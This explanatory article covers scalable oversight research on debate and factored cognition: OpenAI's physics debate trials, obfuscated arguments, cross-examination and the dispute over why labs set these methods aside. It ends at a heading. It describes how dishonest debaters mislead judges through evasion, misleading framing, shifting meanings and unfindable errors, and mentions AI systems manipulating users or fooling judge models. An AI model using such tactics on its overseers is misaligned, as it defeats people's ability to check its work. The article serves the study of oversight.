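# Setbacks for debate and factored cognition in human experiments

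## What debate and factored cognition promised, and why people were used to test them

Debate and factored cognition are two methods of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on how weaker supervisors can judge the work of more capable AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides which wins. Factored cognition splits a hard task into small pieces, and whoever does one piece sees little of the rest. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI published the debate proposal, and Ought, a non-profit research organisation, presented its work on factored cognition. By 2020 both groups had tried their methods with people in place of the AI systems, and neither had a method that worked reliably.

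Both methods address a problem that also comes up when people hire experts. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist earns as much for a plausible wrong answer as for a right one, and the wrong answer may take less work. Training an AI system on human ratings creates the same problem, because it pushes the system towards whatever the raters liked. This does little harm where people can recognise good work. For example, someone who can't program a robot to do a backflip can still tell whether it did one well.

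Some tasks can't be checked that way. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave the example of designing a public transit system. No single person can take in everything relevant to choosing between two designs, and data on how the designs turn out would take ten years to arrive. Reported user satisfaction is one easier measure, but an AI system that maximises it may learn to make the transit system look better than it is or to manipulate the users.

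### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed getting the missing scrutiny from a second AI system as capable as the first. In the simplest version of their game, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each agent only for winning. The two agents can be copies of one model playing against itself, which is how the program AlphaZero became stronger than any human at Go. After training, the model's opening answer can be used without holding a debate, because the model has learned to open with answers it can defend.

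In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice, the first agent, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses.

The judge in this example never hears most of the relevant facts, such as what the beaches are like, the price of the flights or the weather in Alaska in summer. All the possible points and replies form a huge tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argued that one path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each steers towards the points most likely to win. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go masters is the better player by watching one game and counting the score. The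 argument depends on strict rules. A debater who drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii has conceded. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas a speaker in competitive debating has to answer all of them.

Debate then depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the judge can check, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

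Their own experiment was small and used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. Much of the gain came from making the lying debater name a digit at the start. Without that requirement, accuracy fell to 74.4%. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the result concerns near-perfect play in a toy game and gives no evidence that training would find such play.

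### What the mathematics assumed

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent can give it a proof to check, it can solve those in NP. If a second agent can reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H* accepts?", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it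 takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large for it to work through alone. Alice states how many primes there are among all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, of which there are about 10³⁰. Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob points it out. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 splits, only one number is in dispute. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime, and Alice can win only by giving the true count at the start.

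But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and in general he can know that only if he can do the count himself. The theorem assumes he can, because it assumes optimal play, and Irving and colleagues allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. A real debater might be sure that a conclusion is false and still have no idea where the error lies, which makes possible what researchers later named an obfuscated argument. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies only. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power. They defined protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the better expected score even with limited computing time.

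### Factored cognition and amplification

Ought approached the same problem by dividing the labour. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with the questions a person could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. Questions about an unfamiliar part of physics are out of reach, because 15 minutes is too short to learn the subject. The paper then imagines giving that person 100 assistants, each a fast copy of the same person with the same 15 minutes, and giving every assistant 100 assistants as well. The third layer has a million assistants, none of whom works for more than 15 minutes or needs to know the original question. Ought wanted to learn which tasks this arrangement could do and which, if any, it could not.

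Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues set out in their 2018 paper, links factored cognition to AI training. A person receives a hard question and puts subquestions to several copies of the current model. The person combines the replies into an answer, and the model is then trained to produce that answer directly. Copies of the improved model help the person in the next round. At first the model's replies are useless and the person in effect works alone. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use those answers to work out slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. For the transit system, the person might ask which design costs less. A copy of the model could delegate part of that question by asking what comparable projects had cost to build. The person still decides how to weigh cost against usefulness, which brings human values into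 the training.

The split does not have to be efficient, because Christiano and colleagues required only that a person with several copies of the model do somewhat better than one copy alone. They tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the model learned them almost as fast as it did from the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the puzzles, and they wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

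Factored evaluation is a variant that splits up the work of checking an answer, while the answer itself can come from anyone able to produce it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with a request to list the nouns in a sentence. A participant who is producing work must write the list, while a participant who is evaluating only has to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and a verdict on which answer is better can also serve directly as a reward in training.

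That is already close to debate. Irving told Quanta Magazine, for *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debate began as a variant of Christiano's scheme for breaking questions into easier ones. The main difference is that amplification relies on a person to think of the next useful subquestion, while debate leaves that choice to an opponent who has an incentive to find the weak spot. Debate could therefore still work where no human would have known what to ask.

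Both methods therefore require that an expert's knowledge can be broken into steps that a non-expert can check. This is plausible for some kinds of knowledge. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, narrowed down to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. They were less sure about judgments that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, which works well if the pieces simply add up, but often they do not. Experts also use concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, and it is hard to see in advance what the small, checkable steps would be in such cases.

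### People in place of machines

In 2018 nobody could test the hypothesis with AI systems. GPT-2, one of the first language models to attract wide attention, was still a year away. When Irving and Amodei announced the debate proposal in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), they explained that they used images because language models were weak. The situation had improved only slightly by October 2019. Ought had by then built a system on GPT-2 that broke compound questions into parts and looked the parts up on Google, and it answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On a second task, numerical estimation, the model's steps matched those of people 15% of the time.

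*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, therefore proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. They also wanted to study people because they suspected that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses, so that a good enough judge reaches answers far beyond their own ability while a poor one has their prejudices exploited. They admitted that this was only intuition. But if there is a threshold between the two, debate's success depends on which side of it people fall, and research on machines alone cannot settle that. They also noted that people would stay the same even if the algorithms changed.

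Trials with people usually use information asymmetry as a substitute for superhuman ability. The debaters may read a text that the judge cannot see, and they argue by quoting from it. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This is convenient because the experimenter knows the right answer and the quotations give the judge something concrete to check. It is less clear whether it is a good substitute, since showing a judge the missing text fills a gap in knowledge but may not help a judge who cannot follow the reasoning. Irving told Quanta Magazine that the way in which debaters are ahead of the judge may differ from task to task.

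A trial also needs a baseline to compare debate with, and consultancy serves as one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge without an opponent, and the experimenter assigns that adviser the wrong answer half the time. The computer scientist Julian Michael, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human ratings, where a system is rewarded for answers that one rater likes and nobody contradicts it. The even split keeps the comparison fair because a judge who guesses will be right half the time with either method.

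Human trials cannot reproduce debate training, which is the subject of the 2018 proposal. In debate training, a model plays a very large number of debates and reinforcement learning rewards it for each win, so it should learn to use whatever works on its judge. Prompting a model to argue for one side involves no such training. Prompted debates can show whether hearing both sides helps a judge, but they provide little evidence about whether the pressure to win leads to honesty. People who debate for a few sessions are closer to the prompted model. Many are also poor liars, from inclination or lack of practice, and give themselves away. In OpenAI's informal games, two players argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could win by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The liar had to invent details, while the honest player only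 had to look at the picture.

For this reason Irving and Askell worried mostly about misleading successes, in which honesty wins only because the liars were weak. They thought a failure would be easier to believe, since they expected oversight to get harder as systems become more capable. But a failure can mislead too, because the honest side is also human. It can lose because an expert missed a reply that a stronger debater would have found, or because the rules were bad. Something like this happened in their own informal trials. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who sat in picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. For the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, Irving and Askell let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest expert.

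## Three views of what the setbacks show

Some researchers concluded that the setbacks of 2018 to 2020 revealed a real limit of debate and factored cognition. If so, AI labs had good reason not to build on either method. Others think the trials were too small, too early or aimed at the wrong tasks to be strong evidence against them. The labs might also have acted the same way whatever the trials had found, because the methods were expensive, the models were not ready or something simpler worked well enough.

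### A real limit

Beth Barnes and Christiano, who ran OpenAI's debate trials together, were among the first to lower their expectations of debate, which Christiano had helped propose. They had hoped that a judge could trust a huge argument after following one path through it, but their 2020 write-up called this hope "overly optimistic". Because real debaters can't always locate an error, the judge can trust an argument only if the debaters could have checked all of it, or if it would survive a few errors. In complexity theory terms, this shrinks the range of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA. Roughly, MA covers questions whose answers have a proof that one side can write out and a judge can check from start to finish.

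That removes much of the reason for holding a debate. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that anyone with enough computing power to check every step could instead have each side write out its whole argument, and let a model trained to imitate a human checker read both. They also believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust enough. An expert is often right to be 90% sure of an answer, yet can't write an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could verify step by step. A physicist may know from many past problems that one approach will get messy and another won't, and a judge has no practical way to check that experience.

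Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules several times to stop other tricks, such as ambiguous wording and evasive answers, but they could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2021, Barnes said on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the team had considered whether a rule change could fix each failure, and she thought none could fix this one. She said debate was "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and would need another method alongside it.

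She was less sure of the evidence. She told the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that a dishonest debater can produce such arguments. The team had written a number of them, reviewed them and judged that a dishonest debater could get good at making them with practice, but she did not think this should necessarily convince anyone else. It also does not follow directly that labs should have left debate alone. Barnes and Christiano proposed looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or for a way to trust what models learn from data. Whether holding back was right depends on how much of the work that labs need checked is beyond the limit.

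John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had no such reservations. His *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022) calls factored cognition an infinite bureaucracy and debate a jury trial with arguments too long for any juror to follow. People don't regard bureaucracies or juries as especially reliable sources of correct answers, and he saw no reason to expect better of the two methods. He warned readers that the essay was deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered opinion.

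Defenders reply that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, which copies of a helpful assistant would not have. Wentworth thought politics was only part of the trouble. He argued that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that their organisations still work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to delegate a task without losing something important. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what the business wants and a lawyer knows the law, but together they will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. People have had a financial incentive to solve this problem for centuries and have found no good general solution. Given that record, Wentworth thought Ought's trials only confirmed what everyone should have known. He recalls asking Christiano in the summer of 2019 what the fallback plan was for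 when the trials failed. Christiano answered that it was more foundational research, and by Wentworth's account he had moved on to it by 2022.

One reader objected that companies do split up work, and that large ones could not exist otherwise. Wentworth accepted that some problems can be split. But a plan for aligning AI would have to split every problem it meets, and a single one that people can't split without missing something crucial would be enough to ruin it. This is a much stricter test than the one Christiano and colleagues set for iterated amplification, which was a modest gain over a single copy. A method that worked on most tasks and visibly failed on the rest could still be useful, but when an answer leaves out a consideration, nothing in the answer shows that it is missing.

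Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected to the comparison with companies because, in economic models of the firm, waste comes from people wanting different things, and most of it would disappear among workers who shared one goal. Wentworth answered from his own jobs at start-ups of about 20 people, where coordination was still a problem even though hardly anyone schemed for credit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, added that a company has to teach its way of working to every employee, whereas teaching a model an elaborate protocol once teaches all its copies. Wentworth agreed, but replied that if so much depends on this, proposals should make it central and testing it on people should be a high priority.

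### Too weak a test

Ought was already doing some of that testing, but Shah doubted that its failures meant much. In comments on Rafael Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020), he said he thought iterated amplification could work even if nobody ever got people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. He wrote that Ought had tended to try things that would support a case for safety if they succeeded, rather than look for tasks so basic that failing at them would rule out factored cognition.

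Shah's main reason was scale. Suppose each worker can delegate to two others, and delegation goes 99 levels down. The number of workers doubles at each level, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10³⁰. Iterated amplification could approximate this in 99 rounds of training if every round copied the previous one perfectly, and Shah guessed that imperfect copying might multiply the training needed by 100. No trial with people involves anywhere near that many workers. Shah did not expect a small group to manage a hard textbook exercise without extra help, such as software that splits the task or stores solutions for reuse. In Ought's relay game, people took turns at one programming puzzle for a few minutes each. Shah had predicted trouble before anyone played it, so the poor result gave him little reason to change his mind.

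The argument from scale did not persuade Wentworth. He wrote that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any idea by hoping that results would improve at some enormous size. His objection has merit, because if no failure by a few dozen people can count against factored cognition, its supporters need to say what would. Shah's comment on Ought's choice of tasks implies that Ought had not been trying to work this out.

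Owain Evans (2020) linked to Ought's results on factored evaluation in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive. Ought had talked about further experiments, but Wei Dai could find no later update and asked what had happened.

For debate, the complaint is mostly about the experiments that followed OpenAI's trials. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving presented a protocol meant to remove the advantage of obfuscated arguments. Irving was by then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. In the comments, he wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem, so nobody had done enough practical work to get into the details. He wanted more trials with people and new sets of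 questions designed to elicit obfuscated arguments. The institute was offering non-profits and academics grants of up to £200,000.

Irving did not apply this criticism to OpenAI's own trials, which he praised for their high standard. His criticism supports the idea that the field stopped too early. It also means that later, more encouraging studies can't show that the problem has gone away.

Barnes, by then the head of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly supported Irving's side in the same discussion. She found it plausible that her recipe for building an obfuscated argument on any subject does not work. She also thought the honest debaters in her trials may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She still did not think the new protocol should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is.

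In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and Anthropic, Sam Bowman (2023) argued for continuing work on debate with a more modest goal. He wanted answers that people could rely on, even if many questions went unanswered. A judge who thinks one debater did much better can still report 50–50 if that debater's case is incomplete. Bowman said the approach does not work when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. He therefore conceded much of what Barnes and Christiano had found and focused on the remaining questions.

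On those questions Bowman thought the protocol "basically works", though he saw no easy way to make it robust. He worried that judges may have blind spots that training cannot remove, and said there was little good evidence on this. Unlike Wentworth, he found the comparison with a courtroom encouraging. Courts use adversarial methods because everyone's motives are suspect, and Bowman did not want to assume that an AI system believes the answer it picks. Julian Michael, who worked on the human study Bowman described, drew a similar conclusion in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said people should be using debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough for it to matter, although the evidence came from a single domain.

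### Other reasons for the labs' choices

Even if OpenAI's trials had gone well, labs could hardly have adopted debate in 2020 for the hard questions it was meant for, because they would have had to wait for models that could debate. Bowman said in 2023 that his group had used human debaters because language models had until recently been too unreliable to argue about a long story. The models were still not good enough to debate graduate-level science.

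Another candidate is the amount of human time that debate requires. Participants in the New York study came in for several hours a week over several months, and some judges still got questions wrong. Barnes had explained on AXRP that a lab could reduce this time by training a model to imitate the judges and decide most of the debates. But that adds another model that the debaters might learn to fool.

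The labs may also have found that they did not need debate. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, made a similar argument in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Pfau wrote that experience with current models gives strong reason to expect that what they learn on questions with checkable answers will carry over well enough to be useful on looser ones. On this view, the practical relevance of debate depends on how much work it takes to make that carry-over more reliable. Pfau was writing about research priorities and did not say that this was why labs had acted as they did. But a lab that shared the expectation would have little reason to pursue debate, even if the early trials had gone well.

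Barnes had argued the opposite in 2021. If a model has learned how its trainers score it, it will do well on every question they can check, but nobody knows how it will do on the others. Good results on checkable questions are then weak evidence about the questions trainers can't check, which are the ones scalable oversight was meant to help with. If she is right, labs that relied on simpler methods may have saved money but left the problem unsolved.

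This explanation is compatible with either reading of the trials. The limit could be real and the labs could still have ignored debate because of its cost, or the trials could have been poor and the labs might never have considered them. The explanation also leaves open whether the labs chose well.

### What a trial should have to show

Barnes and Irving disagree less about experiments than their positions might suggest. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes said she favoured trials with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted to test whether the method gets the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The baseline test takes a large number of debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow, and nobody in the discussion defended it. Irving replied that getting the design right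 was key. He had told Pfau a few weeks earlier that a high standard distinguished Barnes's trials from some of those that followed.

Researchers have nevertheless often assessed debate by its effect on the judge's accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) lists five studies from 2023 and 2024 that did so. A rough calculation shows the pressure Barnes had in mind. If debate raises accuracy from 75% to 85%, a study needs about 250 debates under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

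High reliability is easier to disprove than to prove. Three wrong verdicts in 20 careful debates are strong evidence against 99% accuracy, but showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 debates without a mistake. The small size of OpenAI's trials is therefore a weaker objection than it sounds, since a few well-run debates can reveal a serious fault. A better objection would be that the honest side used poor tactics, because more debates of the same kind would not correct for that.

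The choice of standard can also change the verdict on a single study. The one Bowman described succeeds by the baseline standard, because judges did about 10 percentage points better with debate than with consultancy. It fails by Barnes's standard, because they also settled confidently on the wrong answer for 6 or 7% of the questions. A baseline is still useful, because a high score may only mean that the questions were easy, and because a lab choosing between two methods needs to know which one does better.

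### Where the views part

Bowman and Barnes agree that debate fails when every honest argument is too long or too fragile for a judge to check. They disagree about how far it is worth pursuing the questions that don't have this problem, and nobody has measured how many important questions do. The corresponding dispute about factored cognition is over how many tasks people could split with more time, more practice or far more helpers. Good results for either method would not settle why the labs made their choices.

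The table sets out what to expect on each disputed point if a given view is correct.

| Disputed point | The trials found a real limit | The trials were too weak a test | The labs had other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does honesty win before a careful human judge? | Not reliably, even after changes to the rules | Usually, if judges have training and may leave a debate undecided | The answer had little effect on what labs did |
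| Can a debater hide an error that nobody can find? | Yes, on many questions that matter | Seldom in practice, or a better protocol removes the advantage | Labs could ignore the problem on the tasks they cared about |
| Can people cut hard tasks into pieces that need little context? | No, because the pieces depend on each other too much | Yes, with more time, better protocols or many more workers | Labs had less need to cut up tasks that one model could do whole |
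| Does debate help people more than simpler help? | Any gain stops short of high reliability | Yes, and the gain lasts on harder questions | The gain is too small to repay the cost |
| Do results improve when models judge and train? | Judge hacking grows along with debating skill | Accuracy rises as debaters and judges improve | Useful results come only once models are strong enough |
| Did the results drive the labs' choices? | Yes, and the labs read them correctly | Yes, and the labs gave up too early | No, the choices followed cost, timing and the success of simpler methods |

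## Does honesty win before a careful human judge? OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang ran debates at OpenAI in which people who understood physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who did not. Barnes and Christiano continued the work in 2020. On AXRP, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for it. The team had people play the game to win, looked for tricks that let a dishonest debater get away with a wrong answer, and changed the rules to block those tricks.

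In the basic set-up that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup*, one debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater weighs as much as the ice cube did and fills the space the cube took up below the surface.

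The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but it chose physics because the judge must then deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. This makes the trials a harder test than most that use information asymmetry, and closer to the situation that worries AI safety researchers.

Suitable questions were hard to find. They had to be questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument could settle. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because videos showed what the spring does but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions were dropped when someone preparing the dishonest case noticed that it was quite reasonable. The team wanted questions that were "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". Failures on questions chosen this way help to locate a fault, but they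 are weak evidence of how often debate would fail on ordinary questions.

### From crowdworkers to a 90% target

The team first planned a conventional study. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would read the transcripts and vote. The team intended to compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier one was people's accuracy before reading anything. The harder one, roughly consultancy without the conversation, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support either the right answer or a wrong one.

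The workers rushed through the tasks, and screening for smart ones did not solve the problem, so the team switched to better judges and let them talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. This failure was more serious because careless reading could no longer explain it.

Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, so they replaced the baselines with a high-reliability standard, the kind Barnes still favoured in 2025. To meet it, judges had to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The players and experimenters also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. This standard was quicker to check than a difference from a baseline, which helped because the team kept changing the rules.

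In theory, a much lower figure would be enough. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, it is the best strategy, and training that finds the best strategy will produce honest debaters. But the team could only observe the dishonest strategies its players thought of. A wide margin against those gives at least some protection against better ones.

By the end of 2019 the team was testing debate mostly on its own members and contractors. When debates failed, it tried to describe the problem precisely and design a rule against it. The team would wait until a version worked reliably before running more debates, choosing harder questions or offering a bounty to anyone who could break it. This method finds faults quickly, but it is less good for showing that a fix has worked, because the people who designed the fix also assess it.

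### Evasion and misleading framing

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters mostly won by avoiding definite answers. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant and added a new question for the honest side to answer. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

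Barnes told AXRP that closer reading would not have solved this. When two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into. The theory assumes that the debaters can, so the rules should use their knowledge to direct the judge's attention.

To address the problem, the researchers gave the debates a fixed structure. Both debaters write at the same time, each supporting an answer with two to four claims in at most 250 characters total. Each then raises objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. The other debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the process repeats until no challenged objections are left or the debate reaches a set number of rounds. The judge decides only the last and narrowest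 dispute, with the earlier rounds available as context, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

A debater who makes a false claim should therefore have to defend it, without being able to change the subject. The team made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. It also told judges to assume that one debater never lies or misleads. A judge can then accept anything both sides agree on and look for evidence of a lie, which is easier than weighing two whole cases. In training, however, both debaters may be lying, particularly at the start. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty might give a model no reason to become slightly more honest.

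Some dishonest arguments contained no false claim to attack. The debater broke the problem down in the wrong way, then said only true things within that framework, which together pointed to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked this framework seemed to do worse than one who made a positive case. Making both sides write at the same time also helped here, because each had to present its own argument before it could criticise the other's.

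In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a further rule against misleading framing. Every round now included the question of which answer was better, given everything said in that round. If the opponent's claims were all true but did not support the conclusion, the honest debater could make this question the subject of the next round and dispute the framing itself.

They also had judges compare two answers to a question instead of deciding whether a claim was true. A claim like "The King of France is bald" is neither clearly true nor clearly false when France has no king, and arguing about such cases wastes the judge's time. The drawback is that the "better" answer can be taken to mean the one with better consequences, which lets a debater appeal to the judge's conscience. On AXRP, Barnes compared this to American policy debate, in which teams sometimes argue that the judges have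 a moral duty to vote for them. She added that the trials had basically assumed that judges would follow their instructions. None of the repairs would work if a debater could persuade the judge to ignore the rules.

### Shifting meanings

Splitting arguments into short pieces also made it easier for debaters to change what a claim meant between rounds. A claim of a few dozen words can often mean two things, and the judge of a late round sees little of the context that would show which one the debater meant earlier. This can happen even in the prime-counting game. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A debater who says there are five can claim that three of them are no greater than 5 and that two lie "between 5 and 10". The debater counts 5 again if the opponent challenges the second claim, but says "between" excludes 5 if the opponent objects that the two ranges overlap.

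The iceberg version of the ice-cube question caused the same trouble in an actual debate. An iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water, and the dishonest debater argued as follows:

- When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower in the water.
- Its displacement therefore increases.
- So the water spills over.

An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms, so it must displace 90 litres of water to float. At first, 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of bubble are below the surface. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 90 litres of it are below the surface. The ice alone now displaces 20 litres more than before, but the total displacement is still 90 litres, so nothing spills.

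If the honest debater challenges the claim that displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, whose displacement has risen from 70 to 90 litres. If the honest debater challenges the step from displacement to spilling, "the iceberg" can mean the ice and the air together, and an increase in their combined displacement would raise the water. Each reply is reasonable on its own. The honest debater can try to explain this switch in meaning in 250 characters, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. They expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

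Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can prepare for every question an opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that did not know what had happened later in the debate. This idea became cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant.

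In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the displacement in the second claim includes the air. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it says only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the last step, because more submerged ice does not mean more displaced water in total. If it says the air counts too, the honest debater attacks the first claim, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. In either case, the judge sees the copy's answer next to the disputed claim and needs to settle only one small point. If the copy refuses to answer clearly, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the refusal.

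The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If copies pick between two meanings by tossing a coin, all ten will agree only about once in 500 tries, so guessing soon produces a contradiction. In the complexity theory analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. This result, like the original one for debate, assumes unlimited computing power.

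People can't be copied, so the human trials needed substitutes for saved copies of the debaters. In one, if an opponent's answer surprised a debater, the two returned to where the unclear phrase first appeared, settled its meaning and continued from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep demanding to go back. It also works best if each debater can predict what the other will say.

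The other substitute used teams of two. When a debater challenged a statement, the opponent's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, also answered the question. The challenger's partner then tried to tell which answer came from that teammate, and a correct guess won the debate. The researchers had not tested this version when they published it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater whose chance of winning had fallen below 50% should issue a challenge, even if the opponent had done nothing wrong.

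Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the machine version of cross-examination has no stable best strategy, which could make training erratic. In that version, a dishonest debater does best by giving answers that all its own copies agree on but that its opponent, also a copy, cannot predict. Even so, they reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and Barnes told AXRP that it was the rule she was most pleased with.

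### Payments and probabilities

In the 2020 trials, the debater who chose the next round's subject could be picked at random. A dishonest debater could then ask the same pointless question whenever they were picked, and the debate would never reach anything the judge could understand. Stalling this way is nearly as harmful as winning, because a method that usually ends in a draw gives no guidance in training.

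Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. After each round, both debaters said whether they would do so. If neither would, the debate ended. If only one would, that debater chose, and if both would, one of them was picked at random. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, because exposing it wins them all back, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points each time without ever finding a mistake.

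Another problem arose with claims that neither side could be sure of. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. A model trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

The repair was to score debaters by how much evidence the outcome provides for one of them over the other. A logarithmic score does this by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to what actually happened. When the claim turns out true, the overconfident debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. When it turns out false, that debater loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. On average this gives

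0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09,

so the exaggeration loses points even though it wins nearly every time. Training then has to maximise the expected score instead of the number of wins.

Answers can also depend on each other. An honest debater may be sure that two of the opponent's claims can't both be true, but not know which one is false. If the debater gives each claim a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. The new rules let the debater say that the second claim has no chance of being true if the first one is. This records what the debater knows, but it does not help the judge find the false claim.

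### Choosing judges and clarifying questions

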